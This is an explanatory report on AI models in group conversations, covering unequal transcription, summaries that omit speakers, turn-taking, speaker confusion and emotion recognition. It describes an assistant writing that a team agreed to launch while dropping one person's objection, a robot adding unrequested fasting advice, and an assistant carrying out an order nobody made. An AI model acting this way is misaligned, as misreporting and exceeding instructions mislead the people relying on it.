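A transcript can also mark words that the software transcribed with low confidence. This would help if it underlined "can" in the colleague's sentence, but it can't mark words that the software left out. A better design would also flag stretches where the software detected speech but produced very few words. The marks would cluster around the colleague's name, and given what Kadoma and colleagues found about captions, readers might take them as a sign that the colleague speaks badly. The product should make clear that the marks indicate low confidence in the transcription.

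Participants should also be able to correct the minutes. In the EU, Article 16 of the GDPR already gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. But most of the work falls on the people whose speech the software transcribes least accurately. If two people each say 1,000 words, with error rates of 25% and 5%, the first has 250 mistakes to find and the second has 50. It would be more reasonable to show each person a few lines about their own position and tasks, and ask them to confirm these before the notes go out.

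### Who gets the credit

A summary can be unfair even when the transcript is perfect. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared this reconstruction with the original speech. If the model could find nothing about a speaker, the summary had left that person out.

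Ordinary similarity scores barely register when a summary omits a speaker, so the study scored each speaker separately. In an invented debate among three people about spending money on doughnuts, leaving one speaker out of the summary lowered a standard score from 0.79 to 0.71, but an accurate paraphrase lowered it further, to 0.62. With speakers scored separately, the omission scored 0.51 and the paraphrase 0.56. The new measure correctly ranks the paraphrase higher, but still penalises it almost as much as a missing person.

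In the real debates, most of the models represented speakers in the middle less accurately, and Gemma 3 and Phi-4 left many of them out entirely. GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Speaking order can correlate with a demographic trait. If managers open and close a meeting and junior staff speak in between, a summariser with this bias will represent junior staff less accurately or leave them out.

Summarising each speech separately, under headings such as position and proposal, and then combining the results helped reduce this bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce it. A note-taker could summarise each participant's remarks in the same way.

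People who spoke languages other than English also fared worse, and the stepwise method did not close the gap. The gap appeared even when the models worked from official English translations. The summarisers may not be the only cause. The translations may have lost some of the content, and the tool that compared texts may be less reliable in languages with little training data.

Most evidence about race and gender in summaries comes from material other than meetings. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined summaries of life stories and found that models emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. Each story had a single narrator, so the study could not test whether a summariser would credit a white woman with a Black colleague's idea in a meeting.

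### Who gets the floor, and a useful answer

An assistant usually relies on the length of a pause to decide when someone has finished speaking. Lin and colleagues point out that this cuts off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, and that the software may merge children's speech with someone else's or drop it. This can happen even if the software would have recognised every word correctly. The person can start again in a private conversation, but in a group someone else may already have taken the turn, perhaps because the assistant's reply changed the subject. Waiting longer before replying would help people who pause, but the assistant would be slower for everyone. It is unclear how much speaking time people lose this way in real meetings.

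Some people may also get worse answers when they do speak. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues put the same questions to three speech models in six accents, with one male and one female voice for each, and collected 2,880 replies. When another language model rated the replies individually, the differences between accents were not statistically significant. But when it compared them in pairs, it preferred the reply to the Eastern European voice 142 times and the other reply 192 times. Eighteen human judges, who did not know which accent had prompted which reply, also ranked the replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly lower than those to American ones. The replies were equally polite, but the poorly rated ones were shorter and vaguer.

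Because each combination of accent and gender had just one voice, something else about that voice could have caused the difference. The study also tested only one-to-one exchanges. If the same thing happened on a team call, everyone would hear the colleague's question get a vague answer and might conclude that the question was poor.

### Whose preferences shape the plan

An assistant that plans for a group can neglect one member even if it hears everyone correctly. Suppose it is choosing between two plans for a team's away day and scores how well each suits each person. Plan A scores 12 for five people and 2 for the sixth, who uses a wheelchair and can't join most of the activities. Plan B scores 10 for everybody. Plan A has the higher average, 10.3 against 10, so an assistant that weights everyone equally and maximises the average will choose Plan A and leave the sixth person out.

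Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure this in *GroupTravelBench* with a fairness score, 100 × min(*u*ᵢ)/max(*u*ᵢ), where *u*ᵢ is how well the plan suits person *i*. Plan A would get 17 and Plan B 100. They gave nine models 650 trips to plan for groups of two to six simulated travellers, and the models' average fairness scores ranged from 42 to 54. This means the worst-served traveller got roughly half as much of what they wanted as the best-served one.

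The models often failed to find out what people wanted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, and no other model discovered more than 31%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fairness score was only two points higher than that of Qwen3.6-Max, which discovered 31%. Asking more questions may therefore do little to make plans fairer unless the assistant also has a good rule for combining the answers.

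These results do not establish demographic bias, because Cheng and colleagues did not break them down by group. The fairness score adds up points for each satisfied preference, so a traveller with few preferences may score low even if the plan suits them perfectly. A plan that everyone dislikes equally can still count as fair.

An explicit rule would let people see and dispute how the assistant chose. The assistant might first discard any plan that breaks a firm requirement, such as wheelchair access, and then choose the plan with the highest average score among those that give everyone at least a minimum score. With a minimum of 5, the team would get Plan B. Maximising the lowest score would also select Plan B, but in other cases it would let the hardest person to please determine the whole plan. If firm requirements come first, people may learn to call every wish a requirement. The team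 could limit how many requirements each person can set, with exceptions for health, disability and religion.

### Measuring bias without labelling the participants

Testing whether a note-taker works worse for Black speakers requires knowing which speakers are Black. This seems like a reason not to measure bias, since it would mean collecting more sensitive data about people who may not have chosen the assistant.

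This is a good objection to labelling people in real meetings, but developers can test their software on volunteers instead, so nobody on the team's call would have to reveal anything about themselves. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) describes the Fair-Speech dataset, which contains recordings from 593 people whose age, gender and ethnicity are known.

Tests with volunteers can mislead if the groups being compared differ in other ways. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that, for no obvious reason, people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate in Fair-Speech, and that the gap between men and women was far larger than in comparable studies. Both results are probably due partly to how the dataset was put together. Some groups are also small, and the 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers are too few to say much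 about that group.

A company could supplement these tests by comparing how often different participants correct their lines in the minutes, without recording anyone's race or accent. A large difference would show that the software records some people less accurately, whether because of an accent or a cheap microphone. People who had given up on making corrections would look well served, so the company would also need to ask those who never correct anything whether their lines are accurate. It would still need to know people's gender to learn whether its summaries credit women less than men, but it could collect this in an occasional voluntary study instead of at every meeting.

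Guessing people's groups from their voices would be a bad way to reduce unequal treatment. The three models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested identified accents correctly 19% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Ambilduke and colleagues warn that such guesses may enable profiling and discrimination. They also found that telling models the speaker's age made stereotypical answers 20 percentage points more common for elderly speakers. A company that collects demographic data for an audit should therefore not give the assistant access to it.

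### The only person who disagrees

Suppose the assistant transcribes all six people equally well, with an error rate of 5% each. Five of them want to launch on Friday. The sixth, who has an accent, says the tests aren't finished and the team should wait. The assistant leaves out this objection and writes in its summary, "The team agreed to launch on Friday."

Measuring word error rates would not reveal the omission. The summariser may have dropped the objection because only one person made it, and might have done the same whoever had raised it. But people whose circumstances differ from the rest of the group's are more likely to be alone in what they need, so dropping lone views could still hurt some groups more than others.

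Language models do seem to underrepresent minority views somewhat when they summarise opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and had models summarise them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented people who thought they were in a minority up to 0.08 worse on tariffs and about 0.02 worse on AI. For randomly chosen groups, the difference was at most 0.002, so the bias is probably real, though small on average. Summarising 1,000 opinions is very different from writing the minutes of a six-person call, where one objection is a sixth of the views expressed and there is plenty of room to include it.

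In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) propose deciding what a summary should say before a language model writes it. Their system extracts each person's opinion on each topic, combines the opinions using a mathematical rule, and has the model put the result into words. On film reviews, this method handled disagreement more consistently across models than having the model do the whole task, though some strong models did well without it.

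Whether the summary keeps the colleague's objection depends on the rule used to choose it. A summary in favour of launching contradicts one person, while a summary against it contradicts five. A rule that minimises the total disagreement would choose the majority's view and drop the objection, as before. Under a rule that minimises the largest disagreement with any one person, the two summaries would tie, because each completely contradicts somebody. Averaging them, as Aghaebe and colleagues do with ties, would make the team sound evenly divided.

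Minutes can report the views separately, as in "Launch on Friday: five in favour, one against because the tests are not finished." Before sending them, the assistant could run Cunningham and colleagues' check by trying to reconstruct each person's position from the summary alone. With the original summary, the reconstruction would have wrongly shown the colleague in favour of the launch. Everyone on the call knows who objected, but later readers may not, so the assistant should ask the colleague whether to include their name.

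## Speaking at the wrong time and confusing the speakers

Participants can correct a summary before it goes out. An assistant that talks during the meeting has about a second to decide whether to speak, and everyone hears what it says. It can go wrong in five ways:

- It replies to a remark that one person made to another.
- It stays silent when someone asks it a question.
- It interrupts a person who has not finished.
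- It repeats an answer that somebody else has just given.
- It credits one person's words to another, and may then carry out a request nobody made.

An assistant with a single user can also interrupt or miss a question, but the other failures can occur only when the conversation includes at least one more person.

### Why a pause means less in a group

A system with one user can reasonably treat a pause as the end of a turn, since nobody else is there to speak. This rule still causes interruptions, because people typically pause for longer within a turn than between turns (*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, 2025). The gap between two speakers is usually only 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025), but a person needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare something to say. People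 must therefore predict the end of a turn while the other person is still talking.

In a group, silence also doesn't show whose turn it is. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) summarises the classic turn-taking rules, which the conversation analysts Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson worked out from recordings. The current speaker can select the next one, such as by naming or looking at them. If the speaker selects nobody, anyone may start. For example, a manager who looks at a guest and says "can you send me the figures?" has selected the guest, while "any ideas?" lets anyone answer. An assistant that only measures silence would answer both questions.

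### Unwanted and missed entries

At each pause, an assistant can err by speaking when it should have stayed silent (an unwanted entry) or by staying silent when it should have spoken (a missed entry). Making the assistant more cautious about speaking reduces unwanted entries but increases missed ones.

Suppose the assistant estimates the probability *p* that the group wants it to speak. If an unwanted entry causes a loss *U* and a missed entry causes a loss *M*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*U* from speaking and *pM* from silence. The assistant should therefore speak when *p* is above *U*/(*U* + *M*). The table shows three thresholds applied to an invented set of 100 pauses. The group wants the assistant to speak at 20 of them.

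| Speak if *p* is above | Missed entries | Unwanted entries | Total cost if *M* = 1, *U* = 1 | Total cost if *M* = 10, *U* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2 | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| 30% | 6 | 12 | 18 | 72 |
| 50% | 12 | 2 | 14 | 122 |

In a brainstorm, an unwanted remark from the assistant can make someone lose a half-formed idea, while if the assistant wrongly stays silent, the group misses a suggestion it can still ask for. If these errors are about equally bad, the 50% threshold is best. In a hospital waiting room, a patient who asks where to go and gets no answer may miss an appointment. If that is ten times as bad as an unwanted remark, the 9% threshold is best, even though the assistant then interrupts people who were talking to each other 32 times.

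*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 16,000 conversations between an assistant and two to six people, all written by a language model. It measured how often Llama spoke when it should have been silent, and how often it was silent when it should have spoken. Because the assistant should speak at only about 14% of turns, the rates are easier to compare as counts per 1,000 turns.

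| Llama 3.1 8B | Unwanted rate | Missed rate | Unwanted per 1,000 turns | Missed per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73% | 13% | 631 | 18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | 52% | 38 | 71 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 23% | 19% | 196 | 25 |

Nama and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a remedy for the fine-tuned model's excessive caution. It prevented 46 missed entries per 1,000 turns but added 158 unwanted ones, leaving nearly two thirds of the model's contributions unwanted. This is an improvement only if a missed entry is at least 3.4 times as bad as an unwanted one. Given how bad each error was assumed to be above, the hospital should choose the model with reinforcement learning, and the brainstorming group should choose the one without it.

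### Do models judge this worse than people?

Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, tested eight language models on transcripts of workplace meetings, company earnings calls and the television series *Friends*. Each of their 120,160 examples stops at a pause, and the model must decide whether a particular person should speak next. The answer is correct if it matches what that person did.

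The best result without special training was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 64% balanced accuracy on the earnings calls. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy when it should speak and when it should stay silent, so guessing scores 50%. Most models spoke too readily. On *Friends*, GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time when someone had directly addressed its character, but it correctly stayed silent only 19% of the time when others had mentioned the character without expecting a reply.

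Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at this task without training, but people found it hard too. Three people read 360 of the *Friends* examples and scored between 60% and 66%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61% on the full *Friends* test, which contained a larger share of the hardest cases. If we weight its results to match the mix of cases the people saw, it scores about 68%, higher than any of the three people.

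The hardest cases also show a problem with the benchmark's answer key. In one, Chandler tells Joey to "Get there faster", and Joey gasps but doesn't speak. The benchmark therefore counts silence as correct and a reply from Joey as a mistake, although a reply would hardly have been an interruption. People got only 28% of such cases right. The low scores show that predicting who spoke next is hard, but they probably overstate how often an assistant would annoy a real group.

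Training helped the smaller models. On the meetings, fine-tuning raised the balanced accuracy of Mistral 7B from 49% to 72%. Much of what the model learned was to speak less. It stayed silent 86% of the time when a conversation did not involve it, up from 15% before training, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 59% when it should have joined in without being addressed.

### Working out whom a remark is for

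An assistant could avoid many errors of both kinds if it knew whom each remark was for. Sapkota and colleagues list 85% as the best accuracy at identifying addressees in online chats about the Ubuntu operating system. A newer test suggests that spoken meetings are much harder. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) used recorded four-person meetings. Without seeing what came next, models and human judges had to say which participant each remark was for, or that it was for the group or nobody in particular.

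On two of the meetings, the human judges were right 67% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 61% of the time. The judges were not native English speakers, so native speakers might have done better. Removing the video and sound lowered Gemini's accuracy only to 60%, while a written label for where the speaker was looking raised it to 64%. Gemini apparently missed much of the gaze information in the video.

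An assistant's task is easier, because it only has to detect whether a remark is addressed to it. *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* (Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a hospital memory clinic, where people may wait all day for tests and results. The robot, ARI, gives directions, answers questions about the café and the buses, and tells jokes. An earlier version responded to every turn, so patients and companions could not talk to each other without interruption.

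In one exchange, a patient asked, "What time is my appointment?" and the companion answered that it was at ten. The robot could not tell from the words alone whether the patient was asking it or the companion. If it had replied, it would have interrupted the companion or repeated the answer.

The researchers labelled recordings from the hospital with whom each person was addressing and whether that person was looking at the robot. They then asked a language model to identify the addressee, with and without the gaze label:

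| What the model received | Accuracy | Remarks to the robot that it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53% | 31% |
| Words and gaze | 85% | 91% |

Moving a threshold could not have achieved this, because it would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The live robot may do worse, because it detects gaze with software, whereas people labelled the gaze in this test. Even at 91%, it would miss about one in eleven remarks meant for it.

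Gaze remains informative in noisy places, according to *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026). But tracking it requires a camera, which visitors may not want in a kitchen, and it doesn't help when someone joins a meeting by phone. A blind patient may also speak to a robot without facing it.

#### Pauses in the middle of a sentence

Even when the robot identifies the addressee correctly, it can still cut off people who pause mid-sentence, as people with dementia often do to find a word. The patient then hears something like "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that" and has to start again. Addlesee and colleagues made the robot check whether a sentence is complete and, if it isn't, ask for the missing part. When someone says "Name a song by..." and stops, it asks "By who?" The person can answer "Queen" without repeating the request. The robot therefore doesn't have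 to wait longer before every reply, although a patient who was about to find the word might still prefer silence.

Patients and staff said the new version was a great improvement, but Addlesee and colleagues don't report ratings or count interruptions in live use. *A Holistic Evaluation Methodology for Multi-Party Spoken Conversational Agents* (2024) proposes experiments with a robot receptionist that would measure how accurately the robot keeps track of people's goals and how people experience the conversation.

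### Hearing two people as one

Even when an assistant is right to speak, it may confuse the speakers and respond to a request that nobody made. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a voice assistant, "Should we order the new pasta?" before a friend says, "No, let's just get the usual." The assistant can mistake the friend's objection for the first speaker's change of mind, and might then order the usual dish before the first speaker has agreed.

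The researchers tested five speech models on about 2,000 synthetic recordings in which a second person interrupts. The models were supposed to take account of useful interruptions, such as a correction, and ignore irrelevant ones, but they did so in only 19% to 24% of cases. After the researchers trained one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, on similar recordings, its score rose from 24% to 83%.

At first, though, the model learned to rely on the words instead of the voices. When Lee and colleagues played it similar sentences spoken by one person, it treated 67% of them as interruptions. They then added training examples with the same words in a single voice, so that only the sound showed how many people were speaking. This cut the false alarms to 16%.

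Instructions helped much less than training. Telling the untrained model that several people were present, and whether to consider or ignore the second speaker, only raised its score to 37%. On 100 real recordings, training raised the score from 17% to 60%, so the trained model still mishandled two interruptions in five.

The low scores of the untrained models partly reflect the researchers' policy, which nobody had told the models to follow. When another language model rated how helpful the replies were, ChatGPT's audio model averaged 4.06 out of 5 without training, close to the trained model's 4.16. Many replies that broke the policy must have been reasonably useful. But a model with a high average can still make a few serious mistakes, which an assistant that places orders especially needs to avoid.

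#### Separating voices before the model hears them

Another approach is to give the model a separate transcript for each person. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*. Two visitors sat on either side of a microphone array, facing the humanlike robot ERICA. Software cleaned up the sound from each visitor's direction and transcribed both at once, even when they talked over each other. The separate transcripts let the robot ask a daughter what she thought of something her mother had said.

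A second model continuously predicted whether the robot should take the turn, and it needed clean sound from both visitors to avoid interrupting them. The demonstration showed that such a system can run in a noisy public place, but Lala and colleagues report no error rates. ERICA's visitors also stayed seated, whereas people in a kitchen move around, so a system there would soon be unable to identify them by direction alone.

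### Nuisance or harm

Most badly timed turns are only a nuisance, because people can ignore or immediately correct them. A badly timed turn becomes harmful when people do not notice its effects in time or cannot undo them.

An altered restaurant order is a nuisance if the customers see it on a screen before they pay. It could cause serious harm if the assistant misheard a friend's remark as permission to remove "no nuts". The assistant should therefore read an order back and wait for the person who placed it to confirm. Asking for confirmation before answering a question about the weather would be tiresome.

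If an assistant mistakes one speaker for another with a similar voice and reveals private information, the harm is immediate because the listener can't forget it. For example, if a colleague sounds like the manager, the assistant might read out another employee's leave record. It should not rely on voice alone for such a request, and could instead send the answer to the manager's own account.

An AI system that talks over someone once is usually just a nuisance. It is more serious if the person was about to object to a product launch on a team call and never gets another chance. A patient who is interrupted three times while asking the same question may stop asking. An interruption rate counts all these interruptions equally, so a product team should also check what the person was trying to say and whether they eventually said it.

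### Letting people decide when it speaks

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to reply only when someone names it. This works well in a text channel, where a typed tag clearly addresses the assistant. In speech, people may mention the assistant without addressing it, as in "the assistant got that wrong yesterday". The rule would also work poorly in a memory clinic, where a patient might not remember the robot's name.

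The main drawback of a mention-only rule is that the assistant stays silent when it should speak but nobody has named it. In Nama and colleagues' conversations, nobody addressed the assistant by name before 86% of the turns at which it should have spoken. They argue that this reflects realistic use, but they instructed the model that wrote the conversations to avoid having people address the assistant explicitly. The figure therefore doesn't show how much help a real group would lose under this rule.

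A more flexible assistant would need to judge whether it has anything to add. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* proposes modelling an agent's motivation to speak, whereas earlier methods mainly predicted the next speaker from the conversation so far. This could help prevent repeated answers. Once the companion has said that the appointment is at ten, the robot has no reason to say it again, even if the patient was looking at the robot. Explicit rules may also help. Mori, Inoue and colleagues, in *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that models tended to pick the same participant too often as the next speaker, and that giving them turn-taking rules reduced this bias.

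People could also control how often the assistant speaks. *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) examines this. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent called Lisa. When Lisa was present for the whole discussion and participants had no controls, they had to manage it by talking to it. One person said, "Hold up, Lisa. You will come after I discuss, okay?" How much they restrained the agent depended partly on whether they saw it as polite and helpful. A mute button would spare people the awkwardness of telling a polite agent to be quiet.

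In another version, the agent stayed out of the discussion until someone invited it in. Pairs often came up with their own ideas first, and the agent then recombined them. Waiting for an invitation might suit a brainstorm better than any threshold, because people get time to think and can still ask for help.

*RESPOND*, a framework for voice agents, has separate controls for how often an agent makes small acknowledgements such as "mm-hmm" and how readily it claims a turn. Separating them is useful because a group may welcome one and dislike the other. But the controls are for designers, who can't know whether a given meeting is a brainstorm or a difficult conversation about someone's work, so the participants should have them too. If they disagree about the setting, it would be sensible to let any one of them quieten the assistant immediately but require general agreement to make it more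 talkative, since those who want its help can still ask for it.

### An overheard mistake about safety

Suppose a household has an assistant that listens continuously but normally speaks only when someone says its name. A father tells his daughter that mixing bleach with vinegar will clean the bathroom better. The mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Neither of them is talking to the assistant.

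The assistant should speak. If a missed warning is 1,000 times as bad as an unwanted remark, then under the formula above it should speak whenever the chance that the warning is needed exceeds 0.1%. But a threshold that low, applied to everything people say, would also make the assistant respond to jokes, films and stories about the past. People who have heard a hundred pointless warnings may ignore the next one or switch the assistant off. The formula leaves this out because it treats each entry separately.

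A narrow exception and a short warning would be better. The assistant could break its silence only for a serious and immediate danger, and say, "Bleach and vinegar together make a poisonous gas." It does not need to say who was wrong. It can wait for the father to finish his sentence if he is only describing the idea, but should interrupt if the daughter is already pouring.

The assistant may itself be wrong. Addlesee and colleagues give an example in which ARI directed people to the café but added that they should fast before their visit, which was not in its instructions. A patient might have gone hungry for no reason. An unrequested warning is even riskier, because nobody has asked a question that would lead them to check the answer. The assistant should therefore intervene firmly only when the danger is well established, and otherwise suggest looking at the label or asking a pharmacist.

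The household should also know about this exception when it sets up the assistant, because the assistant can only catch such mistakes if it processes everything people say, visitors included. A family can reasonably choose a speaker with a wake word instead, giving up the warning for more privacy.

In the team's text channel, the assistant has more time and could correct a colleague privately. That would be kinder if the colleague had only given the wrong launch date to someone who already knew the right one. But if the colleague had written that a machine was safe to open while it was running, the assistant should reply in the channel, because anyone who had read the message might act on it.

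## Misreading and mishandling emotion in a group

An assistant that speaks at a suitable moment can still misread or mishandle people's feelings. It might mistake a joke between friends for anger, or correctly sense that a colleague is upset but say so in front of the whole team. A more accurate model would misread people less often, but it could mishandle their feelings just as badly.

When an assistant misreads someone's emotions in a group, everyone sees its guess, and some may believe it even after the person denies it. In a private chat, the person can correct the misreading in one line without anyone else seeing it.

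### What the labels measure

Emotion recognition in conversation means giving each utterance one label from a fixed list, such as anger, joy or neutral. The system receives the utterance, the earlier turns with their speakers' names, and sometimes sound and video, then chooses the label that seems most probable. Sapkota and colleagues describe early systems that used specialised neural networks to follow each speaker's emotional context. Newer systems often prompt or fine-tune a language model.

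Two common test datasets, MELD and EmoryNLP, come from the television series *Friends*. Annotators labeled each line with the emotion they thought it expressed, so the labels record what observers perceived in an actor's performance, not what the actor felt. People in real meetings also smile when they are unhappy or sound angry when they are only in a hurry.

Observers often disagree even about which emotion they perceive. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four datasets, and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.43 on MELD and only 0.14 on EmoryNLP, not far above chance. Agreement was strong on only 35% of utterances, most of them neutral.

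### How accurate the systems are

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are sad, and a system marks 8 as sad but is right about only 4 of them. Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 44%.

The best F1 scores in Sapkota and colleagues' 2025 survey were 71.9% on MELD and 42.9% on EmoryNLP. Newer results on MELD are similar. *CLEAR* (2026) reports 70.1% when common emotions count for more (weighted F1), but 57.5% when every emotion counts equally (macro F1). The difference matters because 48% of MELD's test utterances are neutral. A program that labelled every utterance neutral would have a weighted F1 of 31% but a macro F1 of 9%.

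The table shows F1 for each emotion on MELD. MiSTER-E, the system in *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), was trained on MELD's training set. Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested a Llama model without that training.

| Emotion | MiSTER-E | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81% | 72% |
| Joy | 65% | 60% |
| Anger | 63% | 56% |
| Surprise | 62% | 56% |
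| Sadness | 50% | 47% |
| Disgust | 43% | 40% |
| Fear | 31% | 33% |

Both systems did worse on sadness and fear than on anger, so software like this would probably detect a quarrel more reliably than quiet distress. The result for fear is uncertain because the test contains only 50 examples of it. Newer commercial models may do better than these two.

Some of the apparent errors are reasonable readings. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues accepted any label chosen by at least one of the five annotators, eight models were right on 79% to 93% of the MELD utterances. This is a lenient test, since an utterance with three different labels has three correct answers. The result also gives little reason to let an assistant announce what someone feels, because when observers disagree, an answer can match one observer's label and still be wrong about the person.

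Access to the speaker's voice helps a model recognize emotion in some conversations more than others. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), a text-only model had a macro F1 of 47% on MELD, while the best general speech model scored 43%. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations between two people, the best speech model scored 77% and the text-only model 54%. An assistant in a chat channel has no access to the voice, so it may miss a good deal.

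#### Differences between groups of people

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial face-analysis programs. One rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled as much, and the other rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Those programs are old and judged still portraits, so the size of the gap may differ for an assistant on a video call.

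The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition partly because people express emotions very differently across cultures and situations. In a team from several countries, a model could mistake one person's ordinary directness for anger and another's politeness for contentment. Transcription errors, which are more common for some accents, would add to the problem by changing the words the model receives.

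### What other people change

Friends often insult each other affectionately. "Brilliant work, genius" might be a joke between two colleagues who have shared an office for years, but an attack from a new manager. The assistant would need to know the relationship to tell which it is. If it tries to calm the two joking colleagues, it embarrasses them and suggests to everyone else that something is wrong.

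People in a group also have feelings about one another, which a single emotion label per utterance leaves out. "I'm fed up" could be about the software, the manager or the guest. A label of "anger" is correct in all three cases, but the right response differs.

A sympathetic reply can disclose private information. If the colleague in treatment writes that they are tired and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry you're going through such a difficult time," it tells five people that the colleague is having a hard time. The colleague must then explain or pretend nothing is wrong. An assistant without access to the private chat could make the same mistake by guessing correctly.

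When someone mentions self-harm in a group, the other members learn about it as well as the assistant. This can help, because a friend may be able to phone or visit at once. But each member may assume that somebody else already has, and some may be vulnerable themselves. The person may also regret having told everyone.

An assistant summarising a quarrel can unintentionally favour one side. Suppose it writes, "The manager has concerns about the deadline, and the guest is frustrated." Both halves may be accurate, but the summary explains why the manager is unhappy and reports only the guest's emotion. It would be fairer to state both people's reasons.

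### Support groups with an AI observer

Some of the best evidence from real groups comes from text-based support groups for Canadians affected by cancer, each with six to ten members and one or two therapists. Leung, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested software that scored members' messages for emotion and warned the therapist about distress. Their study, *Therapist Feedback and Implications on Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator*, recruited 156 participants and 11 therapists.

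Every half hour, members chose emojis to show how they felt, which gave the researchers a better check on the software than an observer's opinion. In the session they analysed, the correlation between the software's negative-emotion score and members' own negative emojis was 0.29 in the first half hour, 0.21 in the second and 0.17 in the third. A correlation of 1 would mean that both always ranked people in the same order. The scores were also not significantly related to results from a standard distress questionnaire. One therapist complained that the software classed a patient's "toxic positivity", a refusal to acknowledge negative feelings, as positive.

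In a related study of these groups, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator (AICF) for Detecting and Monitoring Group Cohesion Outcomes*, Leung, Wouterloot and colleagues (2024) used software to find messages that showed members felt close to one another. The software reached an F1 of 82%, but it misread one member who recalled describing their situation when "we all" did and wrote that "no one even acknowledged it. I was very hurt by that". The software counted this message as a sign of closeness because it contained "we".

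The software predates today's language models, which would probably interpret that complaint correctly. Even a better model would have only what people type to go on, so it would miss distress that a patient hides from the group. The first study excluded people who needed immediate psychological care, so its results don't show how well such a system detects a crisis.

### AI mediators in disputes

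In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller arguing with a buyer about a basketball jersey. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes and an untrained human mediator joined 50. The other 59 had no mediator.

After the AI mediator's messages, the sellers' average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators produced no significant change. Disputes mediated by the AI ended without agreement 47% of the time, compared with 58% with human mediators and 54% with no mediator, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

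Another AI model, GPT-4o, played the buyer in every dispute. Sellers with an AI mediator were the only humans in their conversations, so the experiment couldn't test whether the mediator calmed one person while annoying another. GPT-4.1 also scored the emotions. When the researchers compared 50 of its ratings with people's, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The evidence that the mediator reduced anger is therefore more believable than any claim about sadness or fear.

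The AI may have calmed sellers by proposing ways to settle the dispute. It suggested a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to do so, compared with 7% for the human mediators. If so, an assistant could help people in conflict without telling anyone how they feel.

#### Couples and roommates

*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with couples who argued by text. When someone wrote an aggressive message, the system held it back from their partner and suggested gentler wording. After planned discussions of real disagreements, 31 people rated their own communication on a seven-point scale. The median was 5.0 without help and 5.7 with concrete suggestions. A bare reminder to be less aggressive made no significant difference.

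This design avoids judging anyone in front of the other person. Chan and colleagues warn that if a couple sees a chatbot as a referee, they may compete over who is right and make the quarrel worse. But their results are self-ratings, and only 14 people completed the part of the study about quarrels in daily life. Some of them had no patience for long advice when angry. Couples could also keep their most sensitive arguments out of the study, so it may have missed the ones where bad advice would do the most harm.

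An assistant can also work with people before they meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested the use of AI to prepare people for mediation, using a conflict between roommates, in studies of 38 and 22 people. It measured what participants reported immediately afterwards, not whether they later reached a better agreement. It leaves family and workplace disputes to future work.

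Evidence about emotional support still comes mostly from people talking to an AI alone. Hu (2026) makes this point in *From Dyads to Groups*, but the groups in that study consist of AI agents supporting one person. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) adds that most earlier research looked at single replies or overall outcomes and neglected how tension builds over several turns. Studies with only one human participant can show whether an assistant finds kind words, but not whether it should say them in front of five colleagues.

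### The EU ban at work and in education

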